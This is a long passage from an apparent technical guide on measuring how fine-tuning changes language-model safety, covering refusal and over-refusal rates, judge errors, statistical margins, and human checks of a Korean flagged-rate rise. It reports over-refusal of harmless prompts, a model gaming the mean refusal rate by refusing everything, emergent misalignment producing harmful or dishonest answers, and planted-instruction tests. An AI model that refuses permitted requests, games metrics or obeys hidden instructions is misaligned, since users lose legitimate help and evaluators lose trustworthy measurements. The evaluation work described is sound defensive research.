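A model that refused every prompt would be useless despite a mean refusal rate of 100%. Measuring the over-refusal rate, the share of harmless prompts that a model refuses, would reveal the problem. Good test prompts sound alarming but have an innocent purpose, such as a parent's question about how much paracetamol is dangerous for a toddler. SafeTune uses 1,320 prompts of this kind from OR-Bench and reports the over-refusal rate separately from the mean refusal rate. XSTest, another benchmark, has 250 such prompts.

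The developer has to measure compliance with both harmful and ordinary prompts, because one can rise while the other falls. In the multilingual study, Llama-3.2-3B came to comply with more harmful prompts and fewer ordinary ones.

Fine-tuning can also leave a model unable to give a sensible answer of either kind. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned models on ARC, which contains multiple-choice science questions, and BoolQ, which contains yes-or-no questions. Some of these models then answered safety questions with a single letter or word, as if answering the training questions. These replies contain nothing dangerous, but automatic judges can misclassify them.

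The team measured perplexity with GPT-2, a small older language model, to detect such answers. Perplexity is the exponential of the average −log p over an answer's tokens, where p is the probability GPT-2 assigns to each token. A high value means improbable text, which is often incoherent.

Perplexity could miss another failure, which appeared in SafeTune's clinical assistant. A tester asked how a nurse could take controlled drugs from a dispensing cabinet without leaving a record. The fine-tuned model repeated a stock sentence about regulatory requirements, without answering or refusing. Repeated text is easy to predict, so its perplexity would probably be low. Counting repeated sentences or reading a sample of the answers would catch this failure.

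Harmless prompts also help an audit detect models that have collapsed. When Hawkins and colleagues trained their models for five epochs, compliance with harmful requests often fell to zero, apparently because the models had collapsed. Judged only on safety scores, these models would have looked like the best in the study.

### Broad misconduct

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow task can make it behave badly on subjects that the training data never mentions. Betley and colleagues discovered this effect, called emergent misalignment, in 2025 after training models on code with security flaws. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes one of their control experiments, in which they presented the same flawed code as material for a security course. The broad misbehaviour largely disappeared. The models seem to have learned something from the intention that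 the examples implied.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) treats misalignment as a separate failure from lost refusals. A model with weak refusals gives a harmful answer when someone asks for one. A misaligned model may give a harmful or dishonest answer to an innocent question, so a list of dangerous requests is the wrong test for misalignment. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%.

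The usual test is to ask open-ended questions unrelated to the training data and have a judge grade the answers. The result depends heavily on which questions the developer picks. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe emergent misalignment as broad but uneven across questions, so a small set of questions could miss it. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites evidence that the measured rate of misalignment changes substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, and that the usual test can't distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability.

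Its own benchmark deals with the last problem by covering eight kinds of misaligned behaviour and pairing each harmful training set with a matched harmless one. It also reports ability, coherence and refusals. A developer can create a similar control by fine-tuning a second copy of the model on similar data that experts have checked. If both copies get worse by the same amount, the cause is probably fine-tuning in general rather than bad advice in the data.

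How much effort this deserves depends on the data. Pandey and colleagues tested their legal, cybersecurity and engineering fine-tunes for traits including toxicity, honesty and gender bias, and found little change. A modest set of open questions may therefore be enough for clean data. But risky financial advice looks much like ordinary customer service, and a company could have years of bad advice in its archive without knowing it. Repair may be difficult, since *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that editing the weights after training did not remove the tendency toward misalignment.

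### Writing the scope for one deployment

No developer can test for everything. A workable scope starts from the people who will use the model and what they will do with it:

1. Write down who will use the model, in which languages, for what work and with what tools. Add what the training data contains.
2. For each of these facts, describe the worst plausible change in a sentence specific enough that an answer from the model could confirm it.
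3. Choose a test for each change. Use a public benchmark if its prompts resemble what users will ask, and write new prompts if they don't.
4. Run every test on both the reference model and the fine-tuned one, with the same settings.
5. List what the audit leaves out, and why.

Take an invented clinic in Lisbon that fine-tunes Llama-3.2-3B on its old consultations, in Portuguese and English. Patients will ask the assistant about symptoms and medicines, and some of them write in Hindi. The assistant can read referral letters and book appointments. The clinic's scope might look like this:

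| Fact about the clinic | Change to detect | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Any patient can write to the assistant | It helps with drug misuse or forged prescriptions | General benchmarks, plus requests written by a pharmacist |
| It discusses medicines and symptoms | It gives an unsafe dose or misses an emergency | Cases written and graded by doctors |
| Patients write in three languages | Its safeguards weaken in one of them | The same harmful and harmless prompts in all three |
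| Worried patients ask blunt questions | It refuses to discuss overdoses or injections | Harmless questions from the clinic's own inbox |
| Many old replies follow a template | It repeats a stock sentence | A count of repeated sentences, and a person reading a sample |
| The consultations name patients | It reveals someone's details | Requests for details that occur in the training data |
| Some old advice may be bad | It misbehaves on unrelated subjects | Open questions, also put to a copy trained on checked consultations |
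| It reads letters and books appointments | It obeys an instruction hidden in a letter | Letters with harmless planted instructions, in a test copy of the booking system |

The audit should cover Hindi because patients will use it, even though the training data contains none. The medical cases need doctors, since a multiple-choice exam can't show whether the assistant would send someone with chest pain to hospital.

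Testing in three languages will probably take the most work. SafeTune's seven safety benchmarks and its over-refusal set contain 5,335 prompts in total. Running them in three languages on two models would produce 32,010 answers, and native speakers would first have to check thousands of translations. The clinic could instead use the 440 SORRY-Bench prompts that Hawkins and colleagues have already published in Portuguese and Hindi, which would produce 2,640 answers. The clinic would still need harmless prompts in each language, but it would need far fewer translations.

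The booking system needs its own test. Seth and colleagues did not evaluate instructions hidden in documents, attacks spread over several messages, or harmful images. The clinic can leave out images if the assistant doesn't accept them. Patients will have long conversations, so the clinic needs a few scripted ones in which a harmful request comes late. It should also record that none of these tests would reliably find a change someone had hidden on purpose.

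## Computing the safety metrics

The auditing library's tests produce thousands of answers, which must be reduced to a few comparable numbers. A judge labels each answer, and a formula averages the labels. The formulas are simple, but the same label can mean different things depending on the judge.

### What each score counts

| Score | Formula | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | Harmful prompts refused ÷ harmful prompts asked | Whether the other answers are harmful |
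| Attack success rate | Attempts judged successful ÷ all attempts | How harmful each success is |
| Harmfulness score | Sum of the grades, often 1 to 5, ÷ number of answers | Whether a few answers are very bad or many slightly bad |
| Over-refusal rate | Harmless prompts refused ÷ harmless prompts asked | Poor answers that aren't refusals |
| Capability anchor | Usually correct answers ÷ questions in a task test | Abilities the test doesn't cover |

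A low refusal rate doesn't prove that a model gives dangerous answers, because the rate doesn't distinguish deflections and incoherent text from compliance with a harmful request. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) sorts answers into refusal, deflection, compliance and incoherent text. It counts deflections, which neither decline the request nor provide the harmful content, as safe.

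The attack success rate is meant to measure harmful compliance more directly. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, define it as

ASR = (1/N) Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

where xᵢ is one of N test prompts, f(xᵢ) is the model's answer, and y is the harmful behaviour that the prompt asks for. The judge c gives 1 if the answer carries out y and 0 if it doesn't. The "attack" can be a plain request or one disguised to get past the model's safeguards. The length of the answer matters too. With phrase matching as the judge, changing the number of tokens the model could produce changed the rate by up to 30%, so Mazeika and colleagues fixed the length at 512.

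Some judges count anything except a refusal as a success, which makes the attack success rate 100% minus the refusal rate. Hossain and colleagues do this in SafeTuneBed, which counts any answer without a refusal keyword as a successful attack. Other judges count an answer as a success only if it shows evidence of harm. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on attacking language models and found that 23 gave no definition of harm and only five had developed their own.

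Wan and colleagues gave eight judges the same 1,040 answers, half from Llama-2 and half from Llama-3. The HarmBench classifier rated Llama-2 more vulnerable (4.4% against 1.9%), while OpenAI's moderation tool rated Llama-3 more vulnerable (7.7% against 3.5%). A human reader saw little difference between the models. The judges disagreed partly over what counts as harm. When Llama-3 answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates, two judges flagged it for violence and two treated it as parody. Clear errors also caused some of the disagreement, such as when the moderation tool flagged refusals that mentioned bombs.

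Vishnubhotla and colleagues found a similar gap between compliance and harm after fine-tuning on Alpaca. Compliance rates were generally higher than flagged rates, so the models often gave safe answers that weren't refusals. For the smallest model, the two measures often moved in opposite directions during training, so a developer could report that safety had improved or declined depending on which measure they used.

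Harmfulness scores keep more detail than a yes-or-no verdict, but averaging them loses much of it. Ten answers graded 5 and ninety graded 1 average 1.4, as do forty graded 2 and sixty graded 1, although the ten 5s are probably a bigger problem. Some researchers instead report the share of answers at or above a cutoff, but the result depends on the cutoff. On one set of grades, Wan and colleagues got an attack success rate of 4.6% by counting grades of 3 or more and 1.3% by counting only 5s.

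### SafeTune's seven benchmarks

SafeTune's mean refusal rate combines results from seven sets of harmful prompts. The last column of the table shows how many percentage points the mean moves when the verdict on a single answer changes.

| Benchmark | Prompts | Judge | Effect of one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 400 | HarmBench's Mistral-7B classifier | 0.036 |
| WildJailbreak (disguised requests only) | 500 | WildGuard | 0.029 |
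| AdvBench | 520 | Match with opening refusal phrases | 0.027 |
| SORRY-Bench | 450 | Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | 0.032 |
| HEx-PHI | 200 | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.071 |
| OR-Bench, toxic part | 655 | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.022 |
| AILuminate | 1,290 | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.011 |

The Llama judge scores three of the seven benchmarks. If it failed to recognise refusals in an extra 10% of all answers on those three, the mean across the seven would fall by 10 × 3/7, or 4.3 points. An error of the same size before and after fine-tuning would not affect the measured drift. But fine-tuning often changes how a model words its answers, so the error may change.

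The meaning of "refusal rate" also varies slightly between rows. HarmBench's classifier checks whether an answer carries out the request, so SafeTune's HarmBench figure is probably the share of answers that don't, including evasions and nonsense. On AdvBench, an evasion counts as a refusal only if it opens with a familiar apology.

HarmBench's 400 text prompts include 100 requests for copyrighted material, which may not concern dangerous help. Mazeika and colleagues built a separate judge for these requests that detects whether the model reproduced the text. Seth and colleagues list 400 prompts but only the Mistral classifier, not the copyright judge. Looking at the categories separately would help a developer who cares more about drug misuse than song lyrics.

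The same benchmark name can also refer to different sets of prompts. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues) uses 321 HarmBench prompts. Fraser and colleagues use a 440-prompt version of SORRY-Bench, and HEx-PHI originally had 330 instructions. Anyone comparing a SafeTune score with a published one should check the number of prompts as well as the judge.

The 1,320 harmless prompts that SafeTune scores separately come from OR-Bench-Hard. To create the prompts, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (*OR-Bench*, 2024) had a language model write harmful requests and then rewrite each one into five harmless requests that still sounded alarming. Three other models voted on whether each result was safe. The hard set contains the approved prompts that several leading models refused.

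If SafeTune averaged in this set as an eighth benchmark, a repair that made the model refuse another 40% of harmless prompts would raise its mean safety score by 5 points. Keeping the over-refusal rate separate shows the same change as a loss.

The over-refusal rate on this set is useful for comparing a model before and after fine-tuning. It doesn't estimate how often ordinary users will meet a needless refusal, because Cui and colleagues selected prompts that models tend to refuse. A few refusals may also be correct. Cui and colleagues estimate that about 1.8% of the approved prompts could be harmful, and the share is probably higher in a set of prompts that several models declined.

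### The mean and the drift, worked by hand

The mean refusal rate is the unweighted average of the seven rates:

mean = (RR₁ + RR₂ + … + RR₇) / 7

The drift is the fine-tuned model's mean minus the reference model's mean, so a negative drift means the fine-tuned model refuses less often on average. Seth and colleagues publish the means but few of the individual rates behind them, so the counts below are invented.

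| Benchmark | Reference model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 360 of 400 (90%) | 276 of 400 (69%) |
| WildJailbreak | 300 of 500 (60%) | 200 of 500 (40%) |
| AdvBench | 494 of 520 (95%) | 416 of 520 (80%) |
| SORRY-Bench | 315 of 450 (70%) | 225 of 450 (50%) |
| HEx-PHI | 170 of 200 (85%) | 130 of 200 (65%) |
| OR-Bench, toxic part | 524 of 655 (80%) | 393 of 655 (60%) |
| AILuminate | 1,032 of 1,290 (80%) | 903 of 1,290 (70%) |

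The reference percentages add up to 560, which gives a mean of 80.0%. The fine-tuned percentages add up to 434, for a mean of 62.0%. The drift is −18.0 points.

Pooling all 4,015 prompts would give a smaller drift of −16.2 points. The reference model refused 3,195 of them (79.6%) and the fine-tuned model refused 2,543 (63.3%). The pooled drift is smaller because the fine-tuned model's refusal rate fell least on AILuminate, which supplies 32% of the prompts but has only a seventh of the weight in SafeTune's mean. In that mean, one HEx-PHI answer counts more than six times as much as one AILuminate answer.

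Neither method is right in general. Equal weighting stops one large benchmark from dominating, but it treats the seven sets as equally important. Pooling weights each set by how many prompts it happens to contain. Neither accounts for how often the clinic's patients will ask such questions, so the clinic could reasonably choose its own weights, as long as it does so before seeing the results.

### How much of a difference could be chance

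The prompts in a benchmark are a sample of all the harmful requests that people could make. A different sample would give a slightly different refusal rate even if the model were exactly the same. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out how to calculate this uncertainty. For a refusal rate p measured on n independent prompts, the standard error is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Suppose that a model refuses 80% of prompts on every benchmark. Its standard error is then 2.8 points on HEx-PHI's 200 prompts and 1.1 on AILuminate's 1,290. To get the standard error of the mean, square the seven standard errors, add them, take the square root and divide by 7:

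SE of the mean = (1/7) √(0.16 × (1/400 + 1/500 + 1/520 + 1/450 + 1/200 + 1/655 + 1/1,290)) = 0.0072

With equal weighting, the standard error is 0.72 percentage points. HEx-PHI alone contributes nearly a third of the variance because it is small but has the same weight as the other benchmarks. Pooling the prompts would reduce the standard error only to 0.63 points, so equal weighting loses little precision.

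Drift is the difference between two uncertain means. If the two models answered independent samples of prompts, the standard error of the difference would be 0.72 × √2, or 1.02 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 2.0 points.

Two drifts in SafeTune's results are clearly too small to tell from zero: Gemma's 0.0 after training on maths and Qwen's −0.3 after training on code. These two models have a slightly wider margin of error, up to about 2.4 points, because their refusal rates are closer to 50%. Safety could still have changed in either case. Gemma's result could come from a true gain or loss of about 2 points, or from gains on some benchmarks that cancelled losses on others.

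Llama-3.1-8B's drift of −2.8 on maths is borderline. It exceeds the 2.0-point margin, but that margin assumes independent prompts, and many of AdvBench's prompts are near-copies of one another. Mazeika and colleagues count only 58 distinct behaviours among its 520 prompts. If a model always responded the same way to near-copies, AdvBench would be equivalent to only 58 independent prompts, and the margin would grow to about 2.8 points. The other 13 drifts range from −4.6 to −64.5, so they are all larger than this wider margin.

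The true uncertainty could be greater still. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. If the same is true here, the 2.0-point margin should be between 3.3 and 5.0 points, and even Qwen's −4.6 on maths would be in some doubt. These margins also leave out variation from the training run, such as the effect of the random seed.

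In practice both models answer the same prompts, and this usually makes the comparison more precise. A request that is hard for the reference model to refuse is often hard for the fine-tuned one too, so part of the luck of the draw cancels out. Miller gives the formula

SE of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2ρ SE_A SE_B)

where ρ is the correlation between the two models' scores. With ρ = 0.5, the margin on SafeTune's mean falls from 2.0 to 1.4 points.

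On a single benchmark, a developer can calculate the drift and its margin of error by counting the prompts where the verdict changed. Say the reference model refuses 320 of 400 HarmBench prompts. After fine-tuning, the model answers 22 of those 320 but refuses 10 that it used to answer. The drift is −12/400, or −3.0 points. Its standard error is √(22 + 10 − 12²/400)/400, or 1.4 points, which gives a margin of 2.8 points. Treating the two runs as independent would give a margin of 5.7 points, and the developer would dismiss the drop as possible noise. *evalci* (2026) presents a Python library that makes these paired comparisons and also corrects for related prompts.

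The paired calculation requires the verdict on every prompt. Seth and colleagues release only the rates, so outsiders can't apply the calculation to their results without rerunning the models. A developer should save the individual verdicts from the start.

SafeTune's greedy decoding removes another source of random variation but may introduce a bias. Miller advises against changing a model's sampling settings just to reduce noise. In a simple true-or-false example, greedy decoding turns an average score of 67% into 75%. Similarly, a model that declines a request in seven out of ten conversations may appear to always decline it. Fraser and colleagues found that their fine-tuned Llama models were more harmful on average with random sampling than with greedy decoding, though they found no clear effect for their Mistral models. The clinic should therefore test the model with the sampling settings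 it will use with patients.

### One checkpoint, two very different scores

A model's mean refusal rate can differ greatly from its rate on individual benchmarks. The medical fine-tune of Llama-3.1-8B had a mean refusal rate of 56.5% across seven benchmarks, but it refused 79.5% of HarmBench prompts and only 22.1% of AdvBench prompts. The other five benchmarks must have averaged about 59%.

A gap of 57.4 points is too large to be due to chance. The standard error of the difference is 2.7 points, or 5.8 if AdvBench has an effective sample size of only 58 prompts. The remaining explanations are the prompts and the judges. Both differ between the two benchmarks, so the scores alone can't separate their effects.

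The judges could well have caused some of the gap. If the model often responds to harmful requests with vague medical advice, HarmBench's classifier would count those answers as safe because they don't carry out the request, while AdvBench's phrase matcher would count them as failures because they don't start with an apology. The model could behave identically on both sets of prompts and still score high on one and low on the other.

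It is harder to say how much of the gap this explains. When Wan and colleagues gave identical answers to a phrase matcher and the HarmBench classifier, the largest difference between them was 12.2 points. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), a phrase list caught 56.4% of the refusals that human readers identified and mistook 3.8% of compliant answers for refusals. If SafeTune's matcher made errors at the same rates, the true refusal rate r on AdvBench would satisfy

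0.564r + 0.038(1 − r) = 0.221

This gives r = 35%, still far below 79.5%. To account for the whole gap, the judge would have to detect only about 27% of refusals. That's possible if fine-tuning had taught the model to phrase refusals as a doctor would, but a detection rate that low would be unusual for a phrase matcher.

The choice of prompts may matter too. Vishnubhotla and colleagues kept the judge the same and changed only the benchmark, which reversed the conclusion. After Llama-3.1-8B was trained on school maths, its flagged rate was well below the original model's on SORRY-Bench but above it on part of BeaverTails, another set of harmful prompts.

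However, it isn't clear why AdvBench would be harder than HarmBench. The Llama-3.2-3B reference model refused 96.0% of AdvBench prompts and 87.0% of HarmBench prompts, and the clinical assistant trained from it also did better on AdvBench. These figures make the judge a more plausible explanation for the 8-billion-parameter model's result, but they also show that the phrase matcher doesn't always give the lower score.

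A developer with the checkpoint could mostly settle what causes the gap in an afternoon by running both judges on both sets of answers. If the HarmBench classifier also gave about 80% on AdvBench, the cause would be the phrase matcher, and if it still gave about 22%, the cause would be the prompts. SafeTune's `evaluate()` function lets the user name a judge, so the developer could also score both benchmarks with WildGuard. Reading fifty of the answers on which the judges disagree would also help.

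### Models that game the mean

A model that answers every prompt with "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" gets a perfect mean refusal rate, because the formula includes no harmless prompts and gives no credit for useful answers. Seth and colleagues therefore say that the mean describes refusal behaviour but is not a complete measure of safety.

This model's over-refusal rate would also be 100%, which would reveal the problem. Less extreme versions are common. Across 32 models, Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 between the rates of refusing toxic prompts and refusing harmless ones, where 1 would mean that both rates ranked the models in the same order. A developer should therefore expect a repair that raises one rate to raise the other, and should be suspicious of a report that gives only the refusal rate for toxic prompts.

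Capability anchors provide a second check. SafeTune runs two of them on every model: IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. It adds tests that match the training data:

- GSM8K for maths
- HumanEval and MBPP for code
- MedMCQA for medicine
- the professional law questions in MMLU for law

Models trained on Dolly get no extra test.

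Anchors that require a written answer are best at detecting blanket refusal. A model that always apologises would score zero on GSM8K, but its perplexity on Wikipedia could look normal, because perplexity is computed from the probabilities the model gives to existing text, without generating a reply. A multiple-choice test can also miss blanket refusal if the software compares the probabilities of the options instead of reading a reply.

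A model can also do well on the task it was fine-tuned for and be useless at other tasks, and its accuracy on the first won't reveal the problem. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on multiple-choice science questions, its accuracy on them rose from 78.2% to 86.9%. Its flagged rate on harmful prompts also rose, from 27.0% to 48.7%, probably because the judge labelled many of its one-letter replies unsafe.

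The same failure would affect some of SafeTune's benchmarks more than others. A reply of "C" to a harmful request would probably count as safe on HarmBench, because it doesn't carry out the request, and as a failure on AdvBench, because it isn't an apology. The over-refusal rate wouldn't detect the problem, because answering "C" to a harmless question isn't a refusal. IFEval probably would, because a single letter can't satisfy most detailed instructions. The GPT-2 perplexity check probably would too, because it scores the model's own answers instead of Wikipedia text.

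## Checking that a measured change is real

A judge can flag more of a model's answers after fine-tuning even if they are no more harmful than before. Fine-tuning changes how a model writes as well as which requests it will answer, and some judges' scores are affected by writing style. The judge's mistakes may therefore differ between the original and fine-tuned models, and subtracting one score from the other will not remove them if they do.

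### How judge errors distort a comparison

Suppose that a share p of a model's answers are harmful. The judge misses a share β of these and wrongly flags a share α of the harmless ones, so

flagged rate = (1 − β)p + α(1 − p)

If the judge's error rates α and β are the same before and after fine-tuning, the measured change is (1 − α − β) times the true change, so drift can look smaller than it is. The judge can exaggerate drift only if its error rates differ on the fine-tuned model's answers.

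Suppose harmful answers rise from 5% to 15% after fine-tuning, and the judge misses 20% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. The flagged rate rises from 5.9% to 13.7%, so the measured drift is 7.8 points instead of 10. If the fine-tuned model's style also leads the judge to wrongly flag 8% of its harmless answers instead of 2%, the flagged rate reaches 18.8% and the measured drift is 12.9 points.

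Errors like these can reverse a comparison. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had judges grade two models on biology questions with known answers. Google's Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, but grades from two judges put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Both judges were much better at grading Qwen's answers than Gemma's. A fine-tuned model usually resembles its reference model more than Gemma resembles Qwen, so this is probably an extreme case.

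This problem can occur even when a scorer's overall accuracy is high. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) tested how models answer questions about films, cities and scientists that don't exist. The automatic scorer looked reliable overall, with an F1 score of 0.916 out of 1 (F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of true cases that the scorer catches). By its labels, unsupported claims were 9.3 points more common after a follow-up message expressing confidence in the model's knowledge than after a neutral one. A separate rater labelled the same answers, and its labels showed a difference of only 2.3 points, which could be zero. Because the rater was also a language model, the result shows that the two scorers disagree but not which is right.

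Some safety judges change their verdicts in response to style alone. *Style Over Substance* (2026) reports that adding one sentence, without changing the content, flipped 8% to 20% of some judges' verdicts. One guard in commercial use was unaffected, but another was not. Fine-tuning on legal or medical text can change the style of every answer a model gives, so a developer should check whether a judge is sensitive to style before relying on it.

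### One-letter answers

Vishnubhotla and colleagues found an extreme version of this problem in the models that replied to safety questions with a single letter or word. They scored answers to 1,840 harmful prompts with Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier, which flagged many of the one-letter replies as unsafe. One prompt asked for help destroying the evidence of a murder. Before fine-tuning, a Llama model started to refuse but then gave cleaning tips. After training on yes-or-no questions, it answered "FALSE". Llama Guard flagged both answers, so the score for this prompt stayed the same although the answer had changed from harmful to useless.

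The table shows flagged rates for the models trained on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions. SafeLoRA is a repair that adjusts the weight changes after fine-tuning.

| Model | Reference model | After LoRA | After SafeLoRA, safest checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.4% | 10.7% | 3.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1% | 6.5% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.0% | 48.7% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.8% | 35.8% | 18.3% |

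The Qwen3-4B row may overstate both how badly fine-tuning damaged the model's safety and the effect of SafeLoRA, which appears to have more than repaired the damage. Among the Qwen3-4B checkpoints, the flagged rate rose with the perplexity of the answers, so incoherent answers seem to explain much of the increase after fine-tuning. SafeLoRA also made the answers more coherent, which by itself would reduce wrong flags.

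SafeLoRA's benefit was also less consistent when the training answers were longer. On science questions with written reasoning, the LoRA version of Qwen3-8B had a flagged rate of 5.7% and an accuracy of 77.7%. Even the safest SafeLoRA version was worse on both measures, with a flagged rate of 6.6% and an accuracy of 67.8%. For Llama-3.1-8B on school maths, the result depended on which checkpoint the developer chose. The safest checkpoint cut the flagged rate from 6.9% to 2.5% but lost 19 points of accuracy, while the most accurate checkpoint cut it to 3.2% and lost less than a point.

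Comparing a harmfulness judge with a refusal judge can help reveal incoherent answers. Vishnubhotla and colleagues scored their Alpaca models with both Llama Guard and the SORRY-Bench judge, which a separate team had trained on 2,640 human-labelled answers to recognise compliance. The two scores agreed more closely for the larger models. They speculate that the smaller models may have given less coherent answers, which are harder for judges to score. They recommend always reporting perplexity alongside safety scores. For a model that will only answer multiple-choice questions, they also suggest rewriting the safety tests in that format, because this is closer to how people will use the model.

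### A measured rise in Korean

*Lost in Refusal* is the most thorough attempt so far to find out how much of a measured drift is real. The team fine-tuned three versions of Tiny Aya Global, a multilingual model from Cohere with 3.35 billion weights, using different random seeds. The training data was 1,800 harmless examples, made up of 600 everyday instructions, each in English, Korean and Chinese. The team then gave each version 291 harmful prompts from MultiJail, a multilingual benchmark, and Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier from Alibaba's Qwen team, judged the responses.

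In Korean, the flagged rate rose by 12.7 points (95% interval 8.9 to 16.7), from 5.2% to 17.9%. In English it rose by only 0.9 points, which could be chance. The team had preregistered its prediction that the rate would rise more in Korean than in English, recording it publicly when it knew the result for only one of the three seeds. The prediction held for the other two, which were the only real test of it. Nearly everything else in the paper is exploratory.

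The refusal rate fell by 5.3 points in English and by 9.3 points in Swahili, although the training data contained no Swahili. The flagged rate barely moved in either language. A developer who measured only flags would have found drift mainly in Korean, even though refusals had drifted in all four languages.

The team ruled out several simple explanations for the Korean result:

- Poor Korean training data was not necessary. Seven of 30 sampled Korean examples failed a quality check, but after training with no Korean at all the rate was still between 18.2% and 18.6%.
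- The answer limit of 256 tokens had cut off 34% of the reference model's Korean answers at one seed, but only 8% of the fine-tuned model's. When the team generated the cut-off answers again with a higher limit, the rise was 13.2 points.
- Counting only answers that the judge labelled "unsafe", and leaving out "controversial" ones, still gave a rise from 2.7% to 12.7%.

These checks all used Qwen3Guard, so they can't show whether its verdicts were correct. The team therefore labelled 120 answers by hand, 30 in each language, without seeing the judge's verdicts. To pass, a judge had to agree with at least 80% of the labels. Qwen3Guard passed in English and Chinese, only just passed in Korean (24 out of 30) and failed in Swahili.

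Three other judges failed in Korean: PolyGuard with 18 out of 30, IBM's Granite Guardian with 20, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard with 22. Thirty answers are too few to show that Qwen3Guard is the best of these judges, because its true agreement could be anywhere from about 63% to 90% and gpt-oss-safeguard was only two answers behind.

### What human readers found

Human readers then marked pairs of Korean answers, one from each model, without knowing which model wrote which answer. One author did three of the readings. Three other readers were native Korean speakers from outside the team. All the answers came from one seed.

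| Model and reader | Prompts | Reader marked unsafe, before → after | Judge flagged, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Aya, author | 94 | 1 → 5 | 2 → 11 |
| Tiny Aya, author again | 145 | 5 → 11 | 6 → 18 |
| Tiny Aya, reader 2 | 225 | 11 → 28 | 13 → 54 |
| Tiny Aya, reader 3 | 150 | 26 → 52 | 12 → 53 |
| Tiny Aya, reader 4 | 150 | 12 → 39 | 12 → 53 |
| Granite, author | 150 | 83 → 84 | 31 → 66 |
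| Granite, reader 2 | 75 | 9 → 14 | 12 → 30 |
| Granite, reader 3 | 50 | 9 → 20 | 9 → 23 |
| Granite, reader 4 | 49 | 7 → 15 | 8 → 22 |

The outside readers' raw counts for Tiny Aya exaggerate the rise, because the team gave them all 53 prompts on which the judge's verdict had changed but only some of the other 238. For reader 2, fine-tuning added 16 unsafe answers on the 53 prompts and one on 172 of the others. Scaling up the second figure gives

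(16 + 1 × 238/172) / 291 = 6.0 points

The judge's rise for the same seed was 14.1 points, so reader 2 confirmed about 43% of it. Readers 3 and 4 found rises of 10.4 and 9.6 points, or 74% and 68% of the judge's figure. All three readers' rises were statistically significant.

The author's two readings of Tiny Aya, by contrast, detected no significant rise. The team used the exact McNemar test, which considers only prompts where the reader's mark changed. As *MameLoshnLM* (2026) explains for the same test, pairs with the same result before and after carry no information about the difference. If fine-tuning had no effect, an answer would be as likely to change from safe to unsafe as from unsafe to safe.

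In the first reading, the counts and the published p-value imply that five answers became unsafe and one became safe. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur 22% of the time. In the second reading, seven answers became unsafe and one became safe, with a p-value of 0.07. The two readings used different prompts, so their changes can be added together, giving twelve against two and a p-value of 0.013. The team did not plan this calculation, and the author knew which result the team expected, so it is weak evidence of a rise in unsafe answers. Still, the author's readings look more like two tests that were too small than evidence against a rise. The increases they found were 44% and 50% of the judge's, in line with what the outside readers found.

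The author's marks also show how the judge exaggerated the rise. Among the Tiny Aya answers that the author considered safe in the first reading, the judge flagged 1 of 97 before fine-tuning and 6 of 89 afterward. In the second reading, it flagged 3 of 148 before and 9 of 135 after. In both readings, α, the share of safe answers that the judge wrongly flagged, rose to nearly 7%.

Readers 3 and 4 also read answers to 40 English prompts, for which the judge had flagged nine answers from each model. Both readers marked slightly fewer answers unsafe for the fine-tuned model than for the other model. This makes it less likely that they simply disliked how the fine-tuned model wrote.

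The results for Granite 4.1 3B, an IBM model, are harder to interpret. After the same kind of fine-tuning, its Korean flagged rate rose from 19.2% to 40.3%. Readers 3 and 4 detected a rise, but the author and reader 2 did not. The author seems to have applied a different standard. Of the 100 Granite answers that all four people read, the author marked 57 unsafe, while the others marked 20 to 29. Reader 2 mostly agreed with readers 3 and 4 about individual answers and also marked more answers unsafe from the fine-tuned model than from the original, but the difference was too small to be significant. The team calls the Granite rise likely but not established, which seems fair.

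Human labels can also be wrong. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that when human labelers make mistakes, a judge's measured error rates describe only how well it agrees with those labelers. The mistakes carry over into any correction based on the labels.

### Using harmless prompts to estimate the judge's share

An easier check is to run the judge on answers to harmless prompts. If the judge flags only harmful content, the share of these answers it flags should hardly change after fine-tuning. *Lost in Refusal* used the 250 safe prompts from XSTest. The judge flagged 5.6% of Tiny Aya's Korean answers before fine-tuning and 11.1% after.

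Suppose that the new style's effect on the judge caused this whole 5.5-point rise and was equally large for answers to harmful prompts. The real rise would then be 12.7 − 5.5 = 7.2 points. Both figures are uncertain by nearly 4 points, so the interval for the difference is 2.0 to 12.4. The estimate is 57% of the original rise, which is within the range that the human readers found.

The agreement may be partly luck, because the same subtraction gives odd results in the other languages:

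| Language | Change on harmful prompts | Change on harmless prompts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | +12.7 | +5.5 | +7.2 |
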